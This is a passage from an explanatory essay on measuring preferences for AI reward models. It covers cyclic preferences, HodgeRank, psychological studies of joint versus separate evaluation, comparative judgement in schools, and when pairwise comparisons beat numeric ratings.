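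On RewardBench, the new model raised the average score from 74.85 to 82.29 with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but only from 90.56 to 91.90 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each RewardBench prompt has only two answers to rank, so a separate scorer could in principle get every prompt right. The gains are therefore not evidence that cycles are common. They may have come from the longer lists making the model easier to train.

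Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in the design: it can have trouble representing an answer that beats every member of a cycle. With two numbers per answer this is impossible. On the circle, an answer beats only those within the next half-turn, and answers that all lie within one half-turn can't form a cycle. More numbers help, but for any fixed list length there is some cycle that leaves no room for an overall winner. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score:

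*g*(a, b) = *s*(a) − *s*(b) + cyclic term.

An excellent answer can now win on its score, and the cyclic term handles the others. The reported gain on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, was 1.23 per cent with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

### Measuring what the scores leave out

Jiang and colleagues use the same split to measure how well scores can summarise a table of comparisons. Their method, HodgeRank, uses least squares to find the scores whose differences come closest to the table. The remainder is the cyclic part. If the table covers every pair with equal weight, an option's score is the sum of its comparison scores divided by the number of options.

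In the earlier example of 73, 73 and 60 per cent, the comparison scores as log-odds are about 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. A's score is therefore (1.0 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.47, B's is 0 and C's is −0.47.

| Comparison | Value in the table | Explained by scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| C over A | −0.4 | −0.93 | 0.53 |

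The table's values add up to 1.6 around the loop. This sum is called the *curl*, and the remainder at every step is a third of it. If scores explained the table perfectly, the curl would be zero. Exchange rates come very close to this, because otherwise a trader could make money by changing dollars into yen, yen into euros and euros back into dollars.

Jiang and colleagues also define a *cyclicity ratio*, which is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared values in the table. The ratio is about 0.4 here, and it would be 1 for the three annotators above, because there the scores explain nothing. A sizeable ratio doesn't necessarily mean there is a cycle. A still beats C here, because the scores contribute 0.93 in A's favour and the remainder takes away only 0.53. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) also notes that a cycle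 appears only when the cyclic part dominates.

The ratio also depends on how the developer builds the table. Jiang and colleagues tried the method on six films from a Netflix dataset. The ratio was 0.30 when they recorded only which of two films a viewer had rated higher, and 0.77 when they used the difference in stars. No viewer's star ratings can form a cycle, but different viewers had rated different pairs of films, so the averages needn't be consistent with each other. Most of the inconsistency involved *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order changed from one ranking method to another, so the rest of the ranking could still be sound.

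HodgeRank can't detect the median problem, because a table of pairs has no record of what else was available.

### Whether cycles are common, and what they cost to model

Some cycles are noise. Suppose the true scores are 2, 1 and 0, the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right, and a developer compares each pair once. The three verdicts will form a cycle about 13 per cent of the time. The developer needs to repeat the comparisons to show that a cycle is real.

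Tversky ran such an experiment with five gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. From 18 students, Tversky selected eight who had shown signs of cyclic choices in a preliminary session, and each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five. One student preferred the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time.

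Tversky picked both the people and the gambles to produce cycles, so the experiment can't show how common they are. Its basic finding is also in dispute. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, re-examined these data and more than 20 other studies and found no unambiguous evidence of cyclic preferences in individuals. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (2020) reports that early replications supported Tversky but later research cast doubt on the evidence.

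Alternatively, a person might switch between several consistent orderings from one choice to the next. Any single ordering can agree with at most four of the five steps in the student's cycle, so the five percentages should then add up to no more than 400. They add up to 410, but chance could easily produce that difference with 20 choices per pair.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. The researchers had seven models compare 50 items in each of four tasks: judging jokes, choosing whom to sacrifice in a car accident, comparing city populations and comparing the half-lives of isotopes. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four wordings. In nearly all cases, the researchers found that a single ordering plus noise couldn't account for the results. The inconsistencies remained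 when they held the wording and the order of the options fixed. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The test looks for violations of strong stochastic transitivity, which can occur without a cycle, so the result is stronger evidence against a single score with uniform noise than for widespread cycles. Mixtures of consistent orderings often predicted the choices better than a single ordering did. The best-fitting number of orderings ranged from one to nearly five, and a single ordering was enough in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task.

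In other data, cycles are usually present but rare. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports cycles in many standard datasets. Makhijani and Ugander counted how many groups of three options formed a cycle. They found 90 out of 161,700 in a set of 100 jokes, and none in three of seven elections. The highest share was among characters in the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*, at 476 out of 6,545, or about 7 per cent. If results were random, 25 per cent of groups would form a cycle.

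Average accuracy can understate the importance of cycles. In a small example from Duan and colleagues, a model without cycles predicts the wrong favourite in two of eight pairings, yet its accuracy over all the games is only 2 percentage points lower, because those pairs played fewer games.

Even a real cycle may not be worth reproducing. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C might pay a little for each swap and end up with the original option and less money. If a developer picks a winner through a series of comparisons, a cycle also makes the result depend on which pair comes first. Tversky thought that cycles could be a side effect of a sensible shortcut, in which case scores that remove them may be closer to what the person really values. Jiang and colleagues, however, see no reason to treat the scores as more informative than the remainder when a table has a large cyclic part.

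More flexible models also need more data. A hundred options need only 99 independent scores, but they form 4,950 pairs, and a model with a separate term for each pair needs many results per pair to estimate them all. Embeddings reduce the number of terms, as does the approach of Spearing and colleagues, who sort the pairs into a few groups and give all pairs in a group the same departure from Bradley–Terry. Their model predicted held-out games better than Bradley–Terry did in each of nine American League baseball seasons.

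Models that allow cycles are also harder to fit. With ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, the log-likelihood (the measure of fit that the developer maximises) is concave, so it has a single peak. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model capable of cycles has this property. In a cycle of three options, each option wins once and loses once, so the average of the winners' descriptions is the same as the average of the losers'. Concavity would require an option with this average description to beat itself with probability at least the geometric mean of the three winning probabilities, which are all above 50 per cent. But an option's chance against itself is 50 per cent. Losing concavity matters less for neural reward models, because their training has no such guarantee even with ordinary scores.

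## How people judge one option alone and two side by side

Tversky's additive difference model applies only when a person can see both options, so someone who sees a single option has to judge it in some other way. Psychologists study how the two kinds of judgment differ by showing some people two options together and other people only one.

### Two dictionaries

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. One group saw both dictionaries and named the most they would pay for each. Two other groups saw one dictionary each and were told it was the only one in the shop.

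Students who saw both dictionaries would pay more for the larger, torn one. Students who saw only one offered an average of $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. That $4 gap could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but the change in the gap between students who saw both and students who saw one is very unlikely to be (p < 0.001).

In a second experiment, Hsee asked 112 students what salary they would offer a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one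 candidate offered an average of $26,800 to the more experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. This time the separate offers clearly differed, but the smaller difference between the joint offers was uncertain.

Psychologists call judging two options side by side *joint evaluation* and judging each alone *separate evaluation*. Joint evaluation often still produces a number for each option, as when a judge model reads two answers and rates both. The two conditions are ends of a continuum, because someone who values two options on different days may remember the first while looking at the second. A judge model that scores each option in its own prompt, with no memory of the other, is at the separate end.

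### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Most students don't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they know that a torn cover is bad, so they price a single dictionary by its cover. When they see both dictionaries, they can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other. In the programmer experiment, Hsee also asked students to rate, from 1 to 4, how well they could tell whether a value was good. The rating was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for KY experience.

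If this explanation is right, giving people the missing background should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 5 discs and had a "total harmonic distortion" of 0.003 per cent, and the other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01 per cent. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half also learned that most players on the market ranged from 0.002 to 0.012 per cent. The average prices they would pay were as follows:

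| Information about distortion | How students saw the players | 5 discs, 0.003% | 20 discs, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One alone | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, plus the range | Together | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, plus the range | One alone | $222 | $177 |

Adding one sentence about the range made the prices for options judged alone agree with the prices for options judged side by side. A person who knows the scale can judge an option alone, so the reversal comes from missing background rather than separate scoring itself.

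The type of background information matters too. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10 based on an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one score and received either no information about the exam, the average score, or the best and worst scores.

| Information about the exam | Score of 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
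| Average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Range is 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students without any information gave nearly the same rating whatever the score. Those who knew only the average could separate good applicants from bad ones, but their ratings for 1,300 and 1,400 did not differ reliably. A judge who knew only the average could apply a pass mark but would be little help in choosing between two good candidates. Only the students who knew the range reliably distinguished all four scores.

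In some cases, judging options separately gives a plainly wrong ranking. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. The order reversed when people saw both sets together. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated experiments from Hsee's paper in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*. According to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), an abstract for a conference talk about the replication, the preference for less appeared in all three studies it lists, with 403 participants. The gap between the options was 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the originals. The evidence that people prefer more when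 they see both options was weaker, although that is the less surprising finding.

### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

People can lack a stable sense of what even familiar products are worth. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball and two wines. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay for it. Each answer had some chance of leading to an actual purchase.

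The digits are essentially random, but they shifted what students would pay for every product. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar majority valued the better wine above the ordinary one.

The students' prices were therefore reliable for ranking products but not for measuring what each was worth. Even the ranking is reliable only when the prices come from the same person. The group with the highest numbers would pay $26 for the trackball, while the group with the lowest would pay $16 for the keyboard, so comparing those two prices would wrongly rank the trackball above the keyboard.

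Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine and $10 to $50 for the better one. Someone asked whether they would pay $25 for the ordinary wine has no firm basis for an answer, but if they say yes, they must then value the better wine more highly. Later prices stay consistent with the first decision, even though that decision was largely arbitrary. Consistent scores therefore don't prove that there was a true scale behind them.

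The effect persisted even when people had already experienced what they were pricing. In another experiment, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to an unpleasant 30-second tone. The researchers asked some of them whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Participants then named the payment they would need to listen to tones of various lengths. They asked for an average of 40 cents after the 10-cent question and 60 cents after the 50-cent question.

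Other researchers dispute how strong these effects are. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Another team reported a failed replication, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argue that the team's results were entirely consistent with the original study's. Arbitrary numbers reliably shift people's estimates of facts, but results for prices vary from study to study.

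### Putting a name to a magnitude

Prices depend on taste, but people also have trouble naming simple physical magnitudes. In an *absolute identification* task, a listener hears one tone from a fixed set and has to identify it. The psychologist George Miller reviewed such experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Listeners almost never confused two or three tones of different pitch, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. However many tones were in the set, their answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, equivalent to identifying about six tones without error. People can tell apart far more pitches when they hear two tones in succession.

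*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater, 2005) proposes that listeners judge how far the current tone is from the previous one, then use what they know about the previous tone to work out the answer, without relying on a long-term memory of each tone's pitch. The model fits a common error, in which answers drift towards the previous tone. Other models give long-term memory a larger role, so it remains disputed whether the judgement is entirely relative.

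### When the form of the answer changes the order

Preferences can also depend on whether people choose between options or put a price on each. In a standard experiment, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people consider two gambles. One offers a good chance of a small prize, such as an 80 per cent chance of $10, and the other offers a small chance of a large prize, such as a 10 per cent chance of $80. Many people choose the safer gamble but set a higher minimum selling price for the riskier one.

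According to Hsee, the usual explanation is that an attribute counts for more when it is on the same scale as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the size of the prize influences a price more than a choice. The way the gambles are presented may also contribute, because people normally see them together when choosing but one at a time when pricing. When experimenters have used the same presentation for both tasks, the reversal has sometimes disappeared. In both tasks, people then preferred the riskier gamble if they saw the gambles separately and the safer one if they saw them in pairs.

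Ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers can disagree in the same way. In an early study, *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover collected ratings of single answers and comparisons of pairs from people and AI annotators. For both groups, the preferences implied by the ratings disagreed with the direct comparisons about 60 per cent of the time. Tied ratings can inflate a figure like this because they don't show which answer an annotator prefers. Ratings and comparisons agreed much more often in the data Wang and colleagues collected, but there the same annotators had rated both answers before comparing them.

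The disagreement also affected which chatbot looked better. A model trained on comparisons beat one trained on ratings when evaluators compared each model's answers with a reference answer. It didn't have this advantage when evaluators rated the answers one at a time.

### Nearly 10,000 choices between gambles

These experiments show that the other option can matter, but they don't show how much it matters across a wide range of choices. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. Each problem offered two gambles, and the researchers paid participants according to their choice in one randomly selected problem.

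The researchers then trained a series of neural models to predict what share of people would choose each gamble. Each model relaxes an assumption of the one before:

- **Expected utility.** The value of gamble A is Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ, where each *x*ᵢ is a payoff and *p*ᵢ is its probability. A network learns the function *u*, which describes how much people value each payoff.
- **Prospect theory.** The value is Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ)π(*p*ᵢ). A second learned function, π, describes how people distort probabilities, for example by giving unlikely events too much weight.
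- **Unrestricted separate value.** A network can combine A's payoffs and probabilities in any way, but it receives no information about B.
- **Context-dependent choice.** A network receives everything about both gambles and predicts the choice directly.

The first three models score each gamble separately and turn the scores into a probability as the Bradley–Terry model does. The fourth model has no such restriction.

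Peterson and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage of problems in which a model picked the same gamble as most participants. Expected utility reached 81.41 per cent, prospect theory 82.33 per cent and the context-dependent network 84.81 per cent. They also measured the squared error in the predicted share of participants choosing each gamble. This error fell most at the last step, when the model no longer had to value each gamble independently. The network's accuracy gain over prospect theory, about 25 problems in every thousand, comes from the last two steps together, so only part of it is due to seeing both gambles.

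Comparing further models helped to identify which information was responsible. Predictions improved only slightly when the value of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but markedly when it could depend on the payoffs in both gambles. Adding information about the probabilities in both gambles improved them little further.

Some of the largest differences involved *dominated* gambles, where every outcome of one is better than every outcome of the other. Suppose one gamble pays $12 or $13 and the other pays $10 or $11. A model that scores each gamble alone may give them similar values and predict only a modest preference for the first, although the choice is obvious to anyone who sees both.

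An unrestricted network is hard to interpret and needs a lot of data, so the researchers also built a more structured model. It has two versions of *u* and two of π, and small networks take both gambles as input and set how the versions are mixed. One version of *u* treats gains and losses alike, while the other gives losses more weight. For dominated gambles, the model always predicts the same learned probability. It reached 84.15 per cent accuracy and needed less data than the unrestricted network. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, describe it as a version of prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context.

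On datasets as small as those in earlier research, theories designed by people tended to predict choices better than the more flexible machine-learning models did. Participants saw both gambles together, so the study shows that context helps to predict side-by-side choices, but it can't show that those choices were better than choices based on separate values would have been.

### Differences that matter only side by side

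A comparison can draw attention to a difference that has little effect once the choice is over. Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, point out that people often compare options when they choose but then live with only one. For example, a buyer may compare a 3,000-square-foot house with a 4,000-square-foot one, then rarely think about the smaller house after buying the larger.

To test this, Hsee and Zhang asked 249 students to imagine that they had published a book of their own poems. One group considered four possible sales figures together and predicted how happy they would be with each, on a scale from 1 to 9. Four other groups each considered only one figure.

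| Copies sold | Average rating, all four figures shown | Average rating, one figure shown |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all four sales figures (0, 80, 160 and 240 copies) expected selling 240 to make them much happier than selling 80. Groups that each saw only one figure gave similar ratings for 80, 160 and 240. In both conditions, selling no copies was clearly worse than selling 80. Hsee and Zhang conclude that comparison exaggerates differences of degree, but generally not differences between good and bad.

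Students who saw only "240 copies" may not have known whether that was a good result for a poetry book, as with the unfamiliar exam scores. Their ratings could then have been flat because they lacked background, even if higher sales would have made them happier. The two conditions gave almost identical results when Hsee and Zhang replaced sales with grades, which students already know how to judge, and this fits that explanation.

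A further experiment involved real experiences. Students in China could recall a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or recall a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of the students offered both options, 65 per cent chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one option without knowing about the alternative, and rated their experience from −4 to +4. The average rating was 2.41 among those who recalled a success and −0.71 among those who recalled a failure. The size of the chocolate made no detectable difference to their enjoyment.

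Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, retested the theory with 824 people. They reproduced the poetry result, but their experiment with lists of positive and negative words did not consistently show the predicted exaggeration. They did not repeat the chocolate experiment.

Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues that people who see one option alone can neglect an important attribute because it is hard to judge. People who see two options together, he argues, can give too much weight to an unimportant attribute because it is easy to compare. For example, buyers who saw both CD players preferred the one with lower distortion, but most had no way to know whether they would hear the difference. Sellers can exploit either weakness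 by choosing what to show.

How much this bias matters for chatbot answers depends on what makes an answer good. Users usually read only the winning answer, so a small difference in tone or detail may decide the comparison without affecting them. But a calculation mistake matters even if they never see a correct answer beside it.

### Comparative judgement in schools

Schools and exam boards have tried replacing marking with direct comparison. In *comparative judgement*, teachers see two pieces of work and decide which is better. Software then fits a Bradley–Terry or similar model to many teachers' decisions to score each piece.

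Comparing essays in pairs cancels out differences in how strict teachers are. If a strict teacher would take three marks off every essay, the difference between any two stays the same, and so does the teacher's choice. Comparison doesn't cancel out differences in taste, since one teacher may care more about spelling and another about imagination.

The education researcher Alastair Pollitt promoted an adaptive version in *The Method of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* (2012). After a few rounds, the software pairs pieces with similar current scores, because teachers' decisions on those pairs should be more informative. Supporters reported reliabilities above 0.9, which would be very high for marking essays.

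The dispute is over how to calculate that reliability. The usual statistic is

reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − average squared error) / variance of the estimated scores.

If the estimated scores have a variance of 4 and the average squared error is 0.4, the reliability is 0.9. In *Investigating the Reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015), Tom Bramley used simulations to show that adaptive pairing can inflate this figure. An essay that wins its first comparisons by luck next meets other early winners. If it wins again, this counts as a win over a strong opponent, and its score rises further. The scores can therefore spread out even when the essays are equally good. Because the formula counts this extra spread as real differences in quality, even random decisions can produce a reliability that seems respectable.

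Random pairing avoids this source of inflation, but teachers then spend more of their time on pairs where one essay is clearly better. A more direct check is to have two separate groups of teachers compare the same essays, fit a set of scores to each group's decisions, and see how closely the two sets agree.

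## When a noisy comparison beats two noisy scores

Ratings seem to carry more information than comparisons. Developers can turn two different ratings into a comparison, but they can't recover the ratings from it. A rating on a 100-point scale can take 100 values, while a comparison has only two possible results. This makes it hard to see how a developer could gain by collecting comparisons instead.

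Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) set out this puzzle in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* The argument for ratings relies on the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If *Y* is a measurement of *X*, and *Z* is calculated from *Y* alone, *Z* can't contain more information about *X* than *Y* does. Here *X* is the true quality of the two answers, *Y* is the pair of ratings, and *Z* is the verdict.

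The theorem is correct, but it covers only verdicts calculated from the ratings. Someone who looks at both answers and picks one is making a new measurement, with its own errors. That measurement can be either more or less accurate than the difference between two ratings.

A standard reward model calculates its verdict from two separate scores, so the theorem applies to it. A judge that reads both answers together need not work this way. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) tested language models that judge recorded speech and found that their separate scores were only weakly related to their direct verdicts on the same items. Raising the volume had no apparent effect on one judge's scores, yet that judge preferred the louder recording in 59 per cent of direct comparisons. The comparison was more sensitive here, but to a difference unrelated to what the speaker said.

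### The break-even point

Suppose that the true qualities of two options are *q*(a) and *q*(b), and that each score adds an error:

*s*(a) = *q*(a) + *e*(a), and *s*(b) = *q*(b) + *e*(b).

Subtracting the scores gives the true gap plus *e*(a) − *e*(b). If each error has standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ),

so its standard deviation is σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

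A direct comparison estimates the same gap with a single error, whose standard deviation we can call τ. Direct comparison is therefore more accurate when

τ < σ√(2(1 − ρ)).

If the errors in the two scores are independent and each has standard deviation σ, the error in the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 1.41σ. A comparison can therefore be up to about 41 per cent noisier than a single score and still be less noisy than the difference between two scores.

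With Gaussian noise, as in Thurstone's model, the chance of a correct verdict is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z, where z is the true gap divided by the standard deviation. The table uses a true gap of 1 and σ = 1.

| Method | Noise in the estimated gap | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores, independent errors | 1.41 | 76% |
| Two scores, ρ = 0.5 | 1.00 | 84% |
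| Direct comparison, τ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 89% |
| Direct comparison, τ = 1.2 | 1.20 | 80% |

The noisier comparison in the last row beats two scores with independent errors but loses to two scores with correlated errors.

The choice of method matters most for gaps of moderate size. With a gap of 0.1, two independent scores pick the right option 53 per cent of the time and the better of the two comparisons does so 55 per cent of the time, so both are close to guessing. With a gap of 3, the scores are already right 98 per cent of the time.

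A developer can also reduce the noise in scores by averaging. Three independent scores for each option bring the noise in the gap down to 0.82, which gives 89 per cent correct verdicts, about the same as one comparison with τ = 0.8. Whether six scores take more work than one comparison depends on the task. Averaging reduces only errors that vary from one score to the next, not mistakes the rater makes every time.

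### Which errors cancel

The correlation ρ is easier to interpret if we split each error into two parts. One part, *u*, is the same for both options, and the other, *v*, is specific to each:

*e*(a) = *u* + *v*(a), and *e*(b) = *u* + *v*(b).

Subtraction removes *u*, leaving *v*(a) − *v*(b). If the parts are independent, ρ is the share of the error variance that comes from *u*. In the second row of the table, half of the variance is shared, so subtraction removes half of it.

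Strictness is the clearest example of a shared error, and it cancels when a rater compares two answers, as it does when teachers compare essays. The error also cancels when a vague marking scheme leads a rater to give both answers five points too many.

Other errors affect only one answer. A rater might overlook a factual mistake in answer A, or lose concentration while reading answer B. A general preference can also affect the two answers unequally. If a judge gives extra credit for length, answer B to the blue sky question gets more of it because the remark about sunsets makes B longer. Subtracting the scores doesn't remove this advantage, and neither does showing the judge both answers.

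A rater's strictness cancels out only if the same rater scores both options. If a strict rater scores A and a lenient one scores B, the difference in strictness becomes part of the estimated gap. Developers can therefore make separate scores more accurate by giving both options to the same rater, with the same instructions and preferably on the same day.

Comparisons avoid problems with raters' scales, which gives them an advantage over scores from two different raters. When one rater scores both options, a comparison does better only if it reduces the errors specific to each option, for example by drawing attention to a mistake the rater would have missed with that option alone.

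### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues measured both kinds of noise in experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They recruited 100 workers for each of seven tasks, paid each worker 20 cents, and randomly assigned them either to give numbers or to compare pairs. In one task, workers either estimated the distance between two cities or said which of two pairs of cities was farther apart.

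The researchers then turned each worker's numbers into verdicts by comparing answers to consecutive questions, counting a tie as half an error. Five tasks had known correct answers. For the other two, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of image-search results, "error" means the rate at which workers disagreed with each other. The table gives the figures Shah and colleagues published in 2016, with the median time to complete the whole task.

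| Task | Error, comparing | Error, from numbers | Time, comparing | Time, giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
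| Search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage was large only for circles and piano notes. Both tasks involve simple perception, and people are much better at telling two tones apart than at naming one. Counting spelling mistakes was almost equally hard either way, perhaps because workers still had to go through both paragraphs to compare them.

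We can roughly estimate the noise from the error rates. If all the pairs in a task had the same true gap, the noise in a comparison, as a share of the noise in the difference between two numbers, would be about 61 per cent for circles, about 66 per cent for piano notes, and 80 to 88 per cent for ages, distances and spelling. Both numbers came from the same worker, so any constant tendency to guess high or low cancelled out in the difference.

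Shah and colleagues conclude from these results that τ is less than √2 times σ, the break-even point for independent errors. The results don't establish that a comparison is less noisy than a single score (τ < σ). An earlier preprint, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), had assumed this stronger condition.

Comparing was also faster than scoring in every task, taking 44 to 73 per cent as long. Part of the difference may come from entering fewer answers, because the comparison version combined two questions into one.

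Some of the figures changed between versions of the research. The 2014 paper reported an error rate of 46 per cent for distances calculated from workers' numbers, but the 2016 version reported 20 per cent. The 2014 paper also reported a slightly lower error rate for comparison on taglines, at 29 per cent against 31 for separate scoring. The results for circles, ages and piano notes changed little, so they are more dependable evidence that comparing can reduce noise.

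### Estimating many scores on a fixed budget

Many projects need scores for a whole list of items, and here the amount of information in each response matters as well as its noise. Suppose a developer has *d* items and can afford *n* ratings, spread evenly. Each item gets *n*/*d* ratings, so the average squared error in its score is

σ²*d*/*n*.

With 20 items and 200 ratings, each item gets ten ratings and the squared error is σ²/10.

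If the developer collects *n* comparisons instead, spread evenly over all the pairs, and fits Thurstone's model, the squared error is proportional to

τ²*d*/*n*.

The constant of proportionality depends on how widely the true scores are spread relative to the noise. Since *d*/*n* appears in both formulas, the number of items and the number of responses don't affect which method is better. Shah and colleagues note that there was no obvious reason to expect this. A developer who finds that comparisons work better in a large enough pilot can expect them to work better with ten times as many responses.

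The spread of scores matters because when option A wins every comparison, the results show almost nothing about how far ahead it is, whereas separate ratings remain informative however large the lead is.

The proofs don't give a usable break-even point because their upper and lower limits on the error from comparisons are too far apart. In the 2014 paper, the upper limit is at least 400,000 times the lower one. Lee and Courtade later improved the lower limits in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

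When there are many items, all close in quality, recording only the winner of each comparison keeps a fraction 2/π, or about 64 per cent, of the information in the underlying noisy difference. This lowers the break-even noise from 1.41σ to about 1.13σ, so with equal numbers of responses and independent errors, comparisons give better estimates as long as each one is no more than about 13 per cent noisier than a rating. For a single choice between two options, the limit remains 1.41σ because the size of the gap doesn't matter.

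Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise before choosing one. They also checked how well each method recovered the true values in three of their tasks. They drew five workers at random from each group, fitted a model to each set of responses, and averaged the results over 100 such draws. *Kendall's tau* measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

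| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, numbers | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| Distances between cities | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons gave the better ranking in all three tasks. For spelling, where the two methods had similar noise, numeric scores gave slightly better estimates of the values themselves.

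The result for distances should be treated with caution because the 2014 error rate of 46 per cent was revised to 20 per cent, but the tau values are the same in both versions. A tau of 0.085 means that the ranking put only about 54 per cent of pairs in the right order, which fits the original error rate but is hard to reconcile with the revised one.

Evidence from schools also suggests that the number of judgements can matter more than their form. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher analysed English essays from GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at about 16. Examiners had marked each essay several times, and judges had compared the essays in pairs. The researchers tested how well each set of scores predicted the pupils' results on other assessments. Marks predicted those results better when several examiners marked the same essay,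 and better still when the researchers adjusted the marks statistically.

Benton and Gallacher conclude that the number of judgements can explain any advantage of comparative judgement over traditional marking. In an ordinary exam, one examiner marks an essay once, while comparative judgement combines many judgements of each essay. They also note that comparative judgement usually uses more sophisticated statistics. A fair test has to give marking the same number of judgements and the same statistical treatment.

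### What ratings retain when scales are distorted

Comparisons are often recommended because people use rating scales differently. One conference reviewer might give every paper between 0.6 and 1, while another never goes above 0.4. Organisers can try to correct for this, but a few reviews per person may not be enough to estimate how each person scores. John Langford, who chaired the programme of a machine-learning conference in 2012, reported that adjusting scores for each reviewer was generally harmful. A common response is to discard the scores and keep only each reviewer's ranking.

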